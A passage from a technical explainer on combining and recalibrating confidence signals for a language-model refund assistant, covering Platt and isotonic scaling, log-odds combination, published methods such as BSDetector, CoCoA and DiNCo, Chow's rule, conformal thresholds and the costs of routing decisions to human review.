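where $s$ is the raw score. The table uses the log-odds of the score for $s$ and the log loss to choose the two numbers, which gives $a = 0.93$ and $b = -0.75$. The extra number $b$ shifts every score in the same direction. As a result, the average Platt score in the table is 0.90, the same as the share of right decisions, while temperature scaling leaves the average at 0.91. Platt scaling also works on scores that are not probabilities, such as an entropy.

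Isotonic regression starts with the fraction of decisions that were correct at each raw score. If a higher score has a lower fraction than the score just below it, the method merges the two groups, and it repeats this until the fraction never falls as the score rises. In the table, decisions scored 0.95 were correct less often than those scored 0.90. Merging them gives 51 correct out of 60, or 0.85.

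More flexible methods need more labels. The 20 errors in the table put $T$ between about 1.2 and 1.9 with 95% confidence, but they leave $b$ anywhere from −2.0 to 0.5, so they can't show whether Platt scaling needs its second parameter. The lowest isotonic step is based on 20 decisions, and its true share could be anything from 39% to 78%. Temperature scaling is the sensible choice with a few dozen errors. Platt scaling becomes reasonable at around a hundred, and isotonic regression at several hundred, if enough of them fall at each level of the score.

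Recalibration can also make calibration worse. Xia and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probability of Gemma-2-27B's whole answer, and the ECE fell under all four prompt styles they tried, from 0.445 to 0.282 under one of them. They then applied it to a small model they had trained to predict correctness from the answers of several language models. This predictor was already well calibrated, and its ECE under the same prompt rose from 0.069 to 0.202. Fitting a temperature to the rescaled scores brought the ECE back down to 0.062, so Platt scaling had distorted the scale of the scores without removing their information. Recalibration is worth keeping only if it lowers the error on decisions that were not used to fit it.

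### Adding up independent evidence

If two signals are calibrated and conditionally independent, Bayes' rule determines how to combine them. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of all decisions that are right. The odds that a decision is right start at $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and each independent signal multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often that score occurs among right decisions than among wrong ones:

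$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1 \mid c_1, c_2)}{\Pr(Y=0 \mid c_1, c_2)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\Pr(c_1 \mid Y=1)}{\Pr(c_1 \mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(c_2 \mid Y=1)}{\Pr(c_2 \mid Y=0)}$$

The same rule holds for one signal alone. Since $c_1$ is calibrated, the odds after seeing only the first signal are $c_1/(1-c_1)$, so its likelihood ratio is those odds divided by the odds of the base rate. Substituting this for both signals and taking logarithms gives

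$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \operatorname{logit}(c_1) + \operatorname{logit}(c_2) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi).$$

Each calibrated score already includes the base rate, so adding the two scores counts it twice, and the last term subtracts it once. With $n$ signals, the rule subtracts it $n-1$ times.

The refund assistant is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Scores of 0.95 and 0.80 have odds of 19 and 4. The combined odds are 19 × 4 / 9 = 8.4, a probability of 0.894. This is slightly below the base rate of 0.90, even though both scores look high. A calibrated score of 0.80 is below the base rate, so it is evidence against the decision, and here it slightly outweighs the favorable evidence from the 0.95. Ignoring the base rate would give odds of 19 × 4 = 76, a probability of 0.987.

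### Counting the same evidence twice

Two scores of 0.97 combine to 0.991 under this rule. If the second signal merely copies the first, as a second judge with the same prompt and documents nearly does, it adds no information and the true probability is still 0.97. The combined score implies 8.5 errors per 1,000 such decisions, but 30 occur, so the system understates the error rate by a factor of 3.5. A third identical score would raise the factor to about 12.5. Copying a lower score can make the system overstate the error rate instead. Two scores of 0.80 combine to 0.64, but if one is a copy, the true probability is still 0.80, and the employee reviews decisions that are safer than the combined score indicates.

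Most real pairs of signals fall between full independence and one signal copying the other. In the running example, a decision that one signal passes has a 97.7% chance of being right. For decisions that both signals pass, the next table compares the actual error rate with the rates given by the log-odds rule and by a plain average of the two probabilities. The correlation of 0.5 between the signals applies both among wrong decisions and among right ones.

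| Relation between the signals | Decisions both pass | Errors among them | Actual error rate | Log-odds rule | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8,163 | 40 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 8,456 | 120 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Second copies first | 8,750 | 200 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The log-odds rule gives the exact error rate when the signals are independent. When they are correlated, it understates the error rate, by a factor of 2.9 at a correlation of 0.5. The average overstates the error rate unless the signals are copies of each other, in which case it is exact. For most builders, overstating the error rate is less harmful because it leads to unnecessary reviews instead of unexpected errors.

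### What averaging loses

The average is nevertheless wrong in a systematic way. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated. For two signals, the reason takes one line of algebra. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are calibrated, then $\mathbb{E}[c_i Y] = \mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$ for each, and their average $\bar{c}$ satisfies

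$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar{c}\,(Y - \bar{c})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c_1 - c_2)^2\bigr].$$

For a calibrated score, the left side would be zero. For the average, it is positive unless the two signals always agree, which means that high averages should be higher and low averages lower. In the running example, when two independent signals both flag a decision, the average is 0.36, but only 3.4% of those decisions are right. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a general version of the result, in which underconfidence grows with the expected disagreement between the forecasts.

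These results assume calibrated signals, but raw signals are often overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining forecasts, notes that an average can stay overconfident when its sources are overconfident and similar. If two models both output 98% confidence on nearly every request, their average will also be 98% on most requests.

Ranjan and Gneiting propose recalibrating the average with a fitted curve, as the third step of the procedure does. In the running example, the average can take only three values, for two passes, one pass and no passes. With enough labels, isotonic regression would map these values to the correct probabilities, so averaging would lose no information.

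With finer scores, however, the average can put decisions in the wrong order. For example, if one decision has scores of 0.99 and 0.70 and another has 0.86 and 0.86, the averages are 0.845 and 0.86, so the second decision looks safer. But if the signals are independent, the true probabilities are 0.96 and 0.81. Raising a score from 0.86 to 0.99 adds only 0.13 to the probability, but it is a large increase in evidence because the odds rise from 6 to 99. Recalibrating the average can't fix the order, since recalibration never reverses the order of two scores.

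### Learning the overlap from labels

A logistic regression estimates from labelled decisions how much weight each signal deserves:

$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = w_0 + w_1 \operatorname{logit}(c_1) + w_2 \operatorname{logit}(c_2)$$

As with temperature scaling, a numerical optimiser searches for the weights and $w_0$ that minimise the log loss. The log-odds rule is the special case in which both weights are 1 and $w_0$ is $-\operatorname{logit}(\pi)$. If one signal is a perfect copy of the other, the weights add up to 1 and $w_0$ is 0.

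When two signals are partly correlated, each gets a weight of $1/(1+r)$, assuming that they are equally good and that their log-odds follow normal distributions with the same spread and the same correlation $r$ among right decisions as among wrong ones. With a correlation of 0.5, each weight is 0.67 and two scores of 0.97 combine to 0.980, compared with 0.970 if one signal is a copy of the other and 0.991 if they are independent.

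The regression needs a fair number of errors to find such weights. In the running example, 100 labelled errors leave a 95% margin of about 0.2 on either side of each weight, which is barely enough to distinguish 0.67 from 1. Near-copies are harder still, because many pairs of weights fit almost equally well, and the regression may give one signal a large positive weight and the other a negative weight. Requiring weights of at least zero prevents this. The fitted weights also reflect only the overlap in the labelled cases. If the shop changes its refund policy and both signals still rely on the old one, their errors will overlap more than they did in those cases.

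The log-odds rule suits signals such as self-consistency and a lookup in the order records when a test on labelled errors shows that their mistakes are nearly unrelated. Logistic regression is better when the signals tend to make the same mistakes and the shop has at least a hundred labelled errors. With fewer, or none, a plain average is safer than the log-odds rule, which assumes independence. If the shop has some labels, it should use them to recalibrate the average.

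### Combinations that need no labels

Published methods for language models mostly use fixed formulas, because their designers wanted them to work on any task without labelled examples. An early one is BSDetector, from Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*. It is a weighted average,

$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S.$$

$O$ measures how well five further answers agree with the original. Each answer's score is 0.8 times the chance, as estimated by a small language model, that it does not contradict the original, plus 0.2 if the two match exactly. $S$ comes from asking the model twice whether its answer is correct and averaging the replies, with 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". Suppose three of the five further answers repeat a refund verdict and two contradict it, and the model replies "correct"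 and then "not sure". Then $O$ is about 0.6, $S$ is 0.75 and the combined score is about 0.65.

On the GSM8K school math problems, BSDetector reached an AUROC of 0.951 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking the model to assess its own answer scored 0.831, and a simpler measure of agreement scored 0.660. Most of BSDetector's gain came from its instruction to explain the further answers step by step, which the simpler measure lacked, rather than from combining signals. When Chen and Mueller removed that instruction, BSDetector fell to 0.837, almost level with self-assessment alone. Combining signals helped more on TriviaQA, where BSDetector scored 0.792 even without the explanations, compared with 0.689 for the better single signal.

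A weighted average also depends on the units of its parts. The negative log-probability of a long answer can exceed 20, while a measure of disagreement stays between 0 and 1, so the log-probability would dominate their sum. CoCoA, from Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiplies the two instead:

$$u = u_{\text{info}} \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

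Here $u_{\text{info}}$ is an uncertainty computed from token probabilities, $y$ is the answer the user will see, $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are further samples and $s$ is their similarity to $y$. Rescaling either factor multiplies every $u$ by the same number, so their order doesn't change. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, the product worked better than the sum.

The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B. They measure how much the quality of the remaining answers rises as the system withholds the most uncertain ones, up to half of all answers. A score of 0 is no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 is perfect.

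| Method | Evidence | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Degree matrix | Agreement | 0.406 | 0.302 | 0.081 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | Both | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| SAR | Both | 0.414 | 0.455 | 0.077 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | Both | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

Two older combinations did far worse on summaries than sequence probability alone, which needs only a single answer. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to averaging over all the samples, most of which the user never sees. CoCoA scores only the answer the user gets, but it also sometimes did worse than probability alone. When the answer was chosen in a different way, CoCoA based on length-adjusted token probability scored 0.450 on summaries, while that probability alone scored 0.458.

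In a separate test on a smaller Llama model, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that CoCoA ranked GSM8K answers worse than sequence probability did, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.838. CoCoA's ECE was lower, at 0.081 against 0.104. On TriviaQA, the two methods tied on AUROC, and CoCoA had the higher ECE. CoCoA used ten extra samples per question.

The product has a weakness that may not show in average results. If all samples agree, even on a wrong answer, the second factor is zero, so the combined uncertainty is also zero, however improbable the tokens were. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties where errors have serious consequences. This accepts fewer answers, but a high value of either uncertainty is then enough to reject an answer. The two uncertainties must first be put on a common scale.

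DiNCo, from Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, corrects stated confidence before averaging it with self-consistency. It relies on the fact that a model that knows little about a topic may agree with several incompatible claims when asked about each separately. Suppose the assistant says that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and gives this a confidence of 0.9. Asked separately, it gives 0.6 to 14 days and 0.3 to 60 days. Only one can be true, but the confidences add up to 1.8. DiNCo divides 0.9 by 1.8 to get 0.5. In general,

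$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\,w(c)\bigr)}, \qquad f_{\text{DiNCo}} = \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{norm}} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{SC}}.$$

The sum runs over the alternative claims, and the weight $w(c)$ is smaller for a claim that repeats another or does not contradict the original. $f_{\text{SC}}$ is self-consistency. If the answer is 30 days in four of five samples, the final score is 0.65.

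The table shows four of the tests. The three on TriviaQA used token probabilities, and the one on SimpleQA used a version for models that return only text.

| Test | Measure | Self-consistency | Corrected confidence | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | ECE | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | ECE | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
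| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, text only | AUROC | 0.750 | 0.607 | 0.605 |

With Qwen3-8B, the average beat both of its parts, and self-consistency did not match it even with 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation. With Qwen3-1.7B, adding self-consistency doubled the calibration error of the corrected confidence. With GPT-4.1, the corrected confidence was a weak signal, and giving it half the weight produced a far worse ranking than self-consistency alone. The text-only version still had the lower ECE, 0.161 against 0.220, so checking only calibration would not have revealed the worse ranking. When token probabilities were available, DiNCo reached 0.786 with GPT-4.1 and plain sequence probability reached 0.800, a difference that was not statistically significant.

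### Separating shared from unique information

None of these formulas measures how much its two signals overlap. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multiple Uncertainty Sources* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MS-UQ, which is meant to account for the overlap without labels. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), apparently an earlier version, explains the steps.

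The system samples $n$ answers and builds a table of how similar each pair is in meaning. Another language model then extracts the factual claims from each answer, and the system builds a second table from those claims. The two tables can differ a lot. In one example, an answer that names three students and an answer that says "these three became heroes" score only 0.015 for similarity in meaning, although both identify the same three people. But the tables also share much of their information, so joining them side by side would let the shared part dominate.

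Chen and colleagues instead stack the tables into a block $\mathcal{S}$ of size $n \times n \times 2$ and approximate it with $R$ simple patterns, each of which can cover both tables at once. The relative error of the approximation $\hat{\mathcal{S}}_R$ is

$$\epsilon_R = \frac{\lVert \mathcal{S} - \hat{\mathcal{S}}_R \rVert_F}{\lVert \mathcal{S} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If all answers agree in both tables, every entry is 1, one pattern reproduces the block and the error is 0. If five answers have nothing in common, one pattern leaves an error of 0.89, and only five patterns bring it to 0. The method adds up the errors for every $R$ from 1 to $n$, using two different ways of finding the patterns, and takes the total as its uncertainty.

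Chen and colleagues report that MS-UQ consistently beat existing methods on three question-answering datasets. But both tables in the 2025 version come from the same set of answers, so it misses an error that every sample repeats, as self-consistency does. Wang and Zhang therefore classify that version as a sampling method, not a hybrid. The total is also not a probability, so a builder would need Platt scaling or isotonic regression before using it as one.

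### Tuning the weights on graded answers

A builder with labels can let them decide which signals deserve weight. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, used a weighted average with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

A search program chooses the weights that give the highest AUROC on graded answers. It can also choose the weights and a threshold together to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of right answers that the system accepts. The signals include six measures of agreement among samples, two measures based on token probabilities and two kinds of judge.

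In the later version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, which covers six benchmarks and four models, the tuned average beat the best single signal in 18 of 24 comparisons on AUROC and 16 of 24 on F1. This is a demanding comparison because the best signal varied from case to case, and a builder would not know in advance which one it was.

The earlier version gives F1 scores for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The tuned average scored higher on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), tied on two benchmarks after rounding, and scored lower on the other three, by 0.01 on two and by 0.04 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The judges were weak in these tests. On SVAMP, a set of simple math problems, the better judge had an AUROC of 0.51, while the best agreement measure reached 0.88. Tuning can reduce the weight of such a judge almost to zero, which a fixed half-and-half formula can't do.

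Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and found that most of the single signals did better. They do not explain why. Part of the reason may be that many of their signals compare the same 15 samples, since such heavy overlap makes weights hard to estimate. The result is a reason to test a regression before trusting it, especially with many similar inputs.

A more flexible combination is not always better either. The predictor that Xia and colleagues trained takes a question and several models' answers and estimates the chance that each answer is right. It won more comparisons than the standard methods, including stated confidence and token probability. But the version with the most wins overall used only one model's answers and a training method that focuses on badly predicted cases, so better training helped more in that study than evidence from additional models.

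### Comparing the result with the best single signal

The shop should choose the best single signal on the first 1,000 decisions and recalibrate it as carefully as the combination. Otherwise the combination may do better only because it is better calibrated. On the last 500 decisions, the shop should send the employee the same number of decisions under each method, so that neither catches more errors simply by flagging more.

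Those 500 decisions contain about 50 errors, which is often too few to tell whether the combination is better than the single signal. Suppose the combination catches seven errors that the single signal misses, and the single signal catches two that the combination misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur 18% of the time. With four times as many errors and a split of 28 to 8, the probability would be about 0.1%.

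Cross-validation, which Bouchard and Chauhan used, uses every label for both fitting and testing. The shop divides its 2,000 decisions into five parts, does all the fitting on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. The comparison then includes all 200 errors. If the combination is still not clearly better, the shop should keep the single signal, which is cheaper to run and has fewer parts that can fail.

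## Setting thresholds, voting rules and the order of checks

For a signal to have any effect, the shop must decide what happens when it flags a decision. With two signals, the software can stop a decision (send it to an employee) if either signal flags it, or only if both do. With three, it can go by the majority. The table compares these rules on the running example, with independent signals.

| Rule | Errors let through | Right decisions stopped | Decisions to review |
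|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 200 | 450 | 1,250 |
| Stop if either of two flags | 40 | 878 | 1,838 |
| Stop only if both flag | 360 | 23 | 663 |
| Stop if two of three flag | 104 | 65 | 961 |

If one flag is enough to stop a decision, only the 4% of errors that both signals miss get through. A right decision avoids review only when both signals pass it, so the rule stops 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of right decisions. Compared with using one signal, requiring both flags saves the employee work but lowers the share of errors caught from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Under the majority rule, an error gets through when at least two of the three signals miss it, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time.

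The majority rule lets fewer errors through and stops fewer right decisions than a single signal does, but its advantage shrinks when the signals make the same mistakes. Suppose a common cause makes all three signals miss the same 111 errors, as in the earlier example, and a similar cause makes all three flag the same 231 right decisions. The majority rule then lets 136 errors through and stops 247 right decisions.

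Stopping when either signal flags a problem suits actions that the shop can't undo, such as sending a large refund to a new bank account, while stopping only when both do suits cheap or reversible actions, such as offering a small voucher. The shop can use the same signals for both kinds of action and change only the rule.

### When a review is worth its cost

To choose between the rules, the shop needs to compare the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. Let $q$ be the chance that a decision is wrong, $r$ the cost of a review and $L$ the cost of a wrong decision. Carrying out the decision has an expected cost of $qL$. If the employee always finds the right answer, sending it for review costs $r$. Review is therefore cheaper when

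$$q > \frac{r}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $500, the employee should see every decision with more than a 1% chance of being wrong, which means any decision with a calibrated confidence below 0.99.

Studies of language models often express the rule as a point system. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering at confidence $c$ earns $c - (1-c)\lambda$ points on average, so a model should answer when $c$ is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 99 points gives the shop's threshold of 0.99.

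Chow's rule also determines how many flags should trigger a review. With two independent signals, 0.5% of the decisions with no flag are wrong, 27% of those with one flag and 97% of those with two. If a review costs $5, reviewing every decision with at least one flag is cheapest when a wrong decision costs between about $18 and $1,020. Below $18 the shop should review only decisions with both flags, and above $1,020 it should review everything.

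The next table gives total costs at $5 and $500 when the shop stops any decision that either signal flags. These totals assume the employee never makes a mistake, every wrong decision costs the same, the two signals' false flags are independent and the signals are free.

| Arrangement | Errors let through | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, no reviews | 1,000 | 0 | $500,000 |
| One signal | 200 | 1,250 | $106,250 |
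| Two signals, misses correlated at 0.95 | 192 | 1,686 | $104,430 |
| Two signals, misses correlated at 0.5 | 120 | 1,758 | $68,790 |
| Two signals, independent misses | 40 | 1,838 | $29,190 |
| Review everything | 0 | 10,000 | $50,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second signal prevents 80 more errors and creates about 508 more reviews. It saves $40,000 in errors for about $2,540 of the employee's time, so it is worth buying at any price up to $3.75 per decision. At a correlation of 0.95, it prevents only 8 more errors and creates about 436 more reviews. The shop gains about $1,820, so the signal is worth buying only if it costs less than about $0.18 per decision. If the false flags were also correlated at 0.95, the signal would create only 29 more reviews, and the break-even price would rise to about $0.39.

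At these prices, reviewing everything is cheaper than using one signal, or two signals with a correlation of 0.5. Decisions that pass one signal are still wrong 2.3% of the time, which is above the 1% limit, so Chow's rule sends them to the employee too. With two signals, the error rate falls below the limit only if the correlation between their misses is under about 0.26. But reviewing all 10,000 decisions at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, close to a year's work for one person. A shop that can't spare that time has to compare the other rows. It should send the employee the decisions most likely to be wrong until the available hours run out.

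The threshold depends on these assumptions. If the employee misses a tenth of the errors, a review removes only 90% of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from 1% to 1.1%. If instead waiting for a review costs $3 in lost goodwill, the threshold rises to 1.6%. The cost of an error also varies between requests, so the software can compute a threshold for each one. It would be 25% for a mistake that costs $20 and 0.25% for one that costs $2,000.

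A system can have options besides acting or asking a person. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that commits, verifies, tries another path, goes back or abstains, depending on which has the lowest expected loss. For the shop, verifying might mean asking the customer for a clearer photo.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

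Chow's rule needs a trustworthy probability. If the shop doubts its probabilities, it can choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled decisions. But the number of errors it finds depends partly on luck, so the shop also needs an upper bound on the true error rate.

The bound is simplest when there are no errors. If the true error rate among accepted decisions is $R$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ of them is $(1-R)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

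$$R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 accepted decisions contain no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A good system can fail this test. Decisions accepted by two independent signals have an error rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, but a sample of 300 would be free of errors only 23% of the time. With 2,000 accepted decisions, the shop can tolerate up to 12 errors, and the two signals would pass about 80% of the time.

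*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) builds a complete system on bounds of this kind. The system uses language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and it withholds judgement when confidence is low. To set the confidence threshold, it starts at a very strict value, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step it computes an upper bound on the error rate among the accepted cases, and it keeps the last threshold before that bound exceeds the target.

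In the cascade, the cheapest model judges each case first and passes it to a stronger model if its own confidence is too low. Each model's threshold is set using only the labelled cases that earlier models passed on. If the shop allows a 10% chance that the guarantee fails and the cascade has three models, each model's test gets a third of that 10%. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates at the three stages, so it stays within the target if each stage's rate does.

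In one test, Jung and colleagues had models judge summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. They used 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| How the threshold was set | Models | Cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the confidence at face value | GPT-4 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Observed error rate within the target | GPT-4 | 57.7% | 47.5% |
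| Upper bound within the target | Cascade of three | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the observed error rate directly met the target less than half the time, because the procedure stops where the error rate on the labelled cases only just meets the target. Using the upper bound instead met the target almost twice as often, with nearly as many cases judged, though part of the difference may come from using several models.

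*Conformal risk control* gives a different guarantee. Suppose that, at some threshold, the system would carry out $k$ wrong decisions among $n$ labelled ones. The method chooses the loosest threshold with

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For a target $\alpha$ of 1% and 2,000 labelled decisions, $k$ can be at most 19. If new decisions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the next decision then has at most a 1% chance of being both carried out and wrong, averaged over the possible labelled samples.

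This guarantee covers all decisions, including those the system withholds. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that this differs from limiting the error rate among the answers given. If a system carries out only a fifth of its decisions, a 1% limit over all decisions allows 5% of those it carries out to be wrong. A shop that promises customers that 99% of automatic refunds are right needs a limit on the error rate among the decisions it carries out.

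Trying many thresholds weakens either kind of test. Two signals with 20 possible thresholds each give 400 pairs. If the shop tries them all on the same 300 accepted decisions and keeps the best, a bad pair may show no errors by luck. The usual correction divides the allowed 5% among the 400 tests, which raises the bound for a pair with no errors from 1% to about 3%. Getting back to 1% would take about 900 accepted decisions without an error.

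Jung and colleagues avoid this correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most the 5% allowed for a single test. Anyone using two thresholds can do the same by listing the pairs of thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels.

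Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, proved a related result for a system with two thresholds. With $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the numbers of candidates and $n$ for the number of labelled right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, the margin of error is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln T_1 + \ln T_2}{n}}.$$

With high probability, the AUROC on new cases is at most $2\epsilon$ below the AUROC on the labelled cases. With 20 candidates for each threshold and 200 labelled errors, this bound is 0.35, which is far too loose to be reassuring. In the experiments, however, thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset.

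None of these guarantees covers cases of a different kind from those used to set the threshold. Moon fitted a correction on one set of factual questions, TriviaQA, and applied a 0.75 threshold to another, PopQA. The models scored worse than if they had never answered. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious. *Trust or Escalate* kept its guarantee when the new cases compared texts from different models, but that is a milder change than moving to a different dataset. The shop would need to label some warranty claims before using its refund threshold on them.

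### What the checks cost

Repeated samples and second models take computing time on every decision, including the many that were already right. Xue and colleagues estimate that using a model with 70 billion parameters to check one with 7 billion adds ten times the computation of self-consistency alone. The added computation also depends on how many parameters the checker uses for each token. Mixtral, one of their best checkers for a small computing budget, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token.

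Running the checks side by side takes only as long as the slowest one, while running them in sequence saves computation but makes some customers wait longer. If one check takes two seconds and another takes six, every decision takes six seconds when they run side by side. If the fast check runs first and the slow one follows in 30% of cases, the average wait is 3.8 seconds, but customers in those 30% of cases wait eight.

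The shop also has to pay for labels before it knows whether the second signal is any good. Finding 200 errors takes about 2,000 labelled decisions, which cost $10,000 at $5 each. At a gain of $0.18 per decision, the shop would need about 55,000 decisions to recover that, even if running the signal were free. Setting one threshold can take fewer labels. For one small model at a threshold of 0.75, Moon's external filter did worse than never answering when fitted on 100 labelled questions and better when fitted on 200. Using all 2,540 improved it only a little more.

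A system that can abstain also withholds good answers, and this drawback is the easiest to overlook. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with and without the option to abstain. The option cut wrong answers from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but it also cut right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. In the shop, an employee reviews each withheld decision and finishes the job, which causes some delay. In a service with nobody to take over, the user gets no answer, and $r$ in Chow's rule becomes the value of the lost answer.

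### When to run the second check

A common way to save money is to run a cheap check on every decision and an expensive one on only some of them. The saving depends on which decisions go to the second check.

In the running example, the first signal flags 1,250 decisions and passes 8,750. Suppose the shop runs the second signal only on the flagged decisions and carries out those that the second signal passes. This avoids 87.5% of the second checks, but it is the same as the rule "stop only if both flag". The second signal never checks the 200 errors that the first signal missed, and it passes another 160.

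Running the second signal only on decisions that the first one passed applies the rule "stop if either flags". It lets through only 40 errors, the same as running both signals on every decision, because the employee reviews the 1,250 decisions flagged by the first signal either way. This saves only 12.5% of the second checks.

Xue and colleagues tested a compromise. Their system takes ten samples from the model and measures how much they disagree. It accepts the answer if they disagree very little and rejects it if they disagree a lot. In between, it calls a second model and decides based on how well the two models' answers match.

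The experiments used 20 pairs of models and three sets of factual questions. When the strongest model did the checking, the system needed to call it on only 40% to 49% of questions to get 70% of the largest possible improvement in AUROC. Getting 95% of the improvement required calling it on 72% to 87% of questions, which is 13.5% to 28% fewer calls than checking every question.

Xue and colleagues accept an answer without consulting a second model when the first model's samples agree. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* argues that this skips the check in the cases where disagreement between models is the best guide to errors.

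The two findings answer different questions. Xue and colleagues measured how much each call improves overall performance, and a call that checks an uncertain answer is more likely to be checking a wrong one. Hamidieh and colleagues examined where the second model's evidence is most informative. Neither paper's main experiments compare using the same number of calls on confident answers and on uncertain ones. Xue and colleagues use labelled cases to choose the lower edge of the middle range, so their method could extend the range to the most confident answers if the data favoured that.

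The choice between them depends partly on the cost of an error. Suppose the 8,750 decisions that pass the first signal fall into the two groups below. The second check catches 80% of the errors in the group with middling scores but only 20% in the group with high scores, and it flags 5% of the right decisions in both. The last two columns give the value of one call after subtracting $5 for each extra review.

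| First signal's score | Decisions | Errors | Errors caught | Value per call, $500 errors | Value per call, $15 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 1,750 | 120 | 96 | $26.92 | $0.32 |
| High | 7,000 | 80 | 16 | $0.88 | −$0.22 |

If an error costs $500, the second check is worth up to $0.88 even on high-scoring answers, though it catches few errors there. If an error costs $15, checking high-scoring answers loses money, so the shop should check only those with middling scores. The order that Xue and colleagues tested therefore makes sense when errors are cheap or checks are expensive. When errors are costly, it makes sense to check confident answers as well.

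A cascade that starts with a cheap model faces the same problem, because a confident error by that model is final. Jung and colleagues limit these errors by setting the cheap model's threshold using labelled cases, which show how often it is confidently wrong. On a set of chatbot comparisons, their cascade judged 79.1% of cases and agreed with people on over 80% of those. Models cheaper than GPT-4 made 88.1% of the judgements. But that target allows one disagreement in five. With a 1% limit, a cheap model would rarely be reliable enough to make the final decision.

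### Whether the model can apply the threshold itself

The shop could skip the outside rule and tell the assistant to abstain whenever its confidence is below 99%. This works only if the model has a useful estimate of its own accuracy and acts on the threshold. The findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether models do this.

The models tested in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, published in January, failed to abstain when they should have. They kept answering almost every question as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

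The models scored better when code outside them applied the threshold to their stated confidence. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69. But every model still scored below 0, which is what it would have scored by always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest, going from −0.688 to −0.004. Many of the stated confidences were far too high, and applying the right threshold can't correct that.

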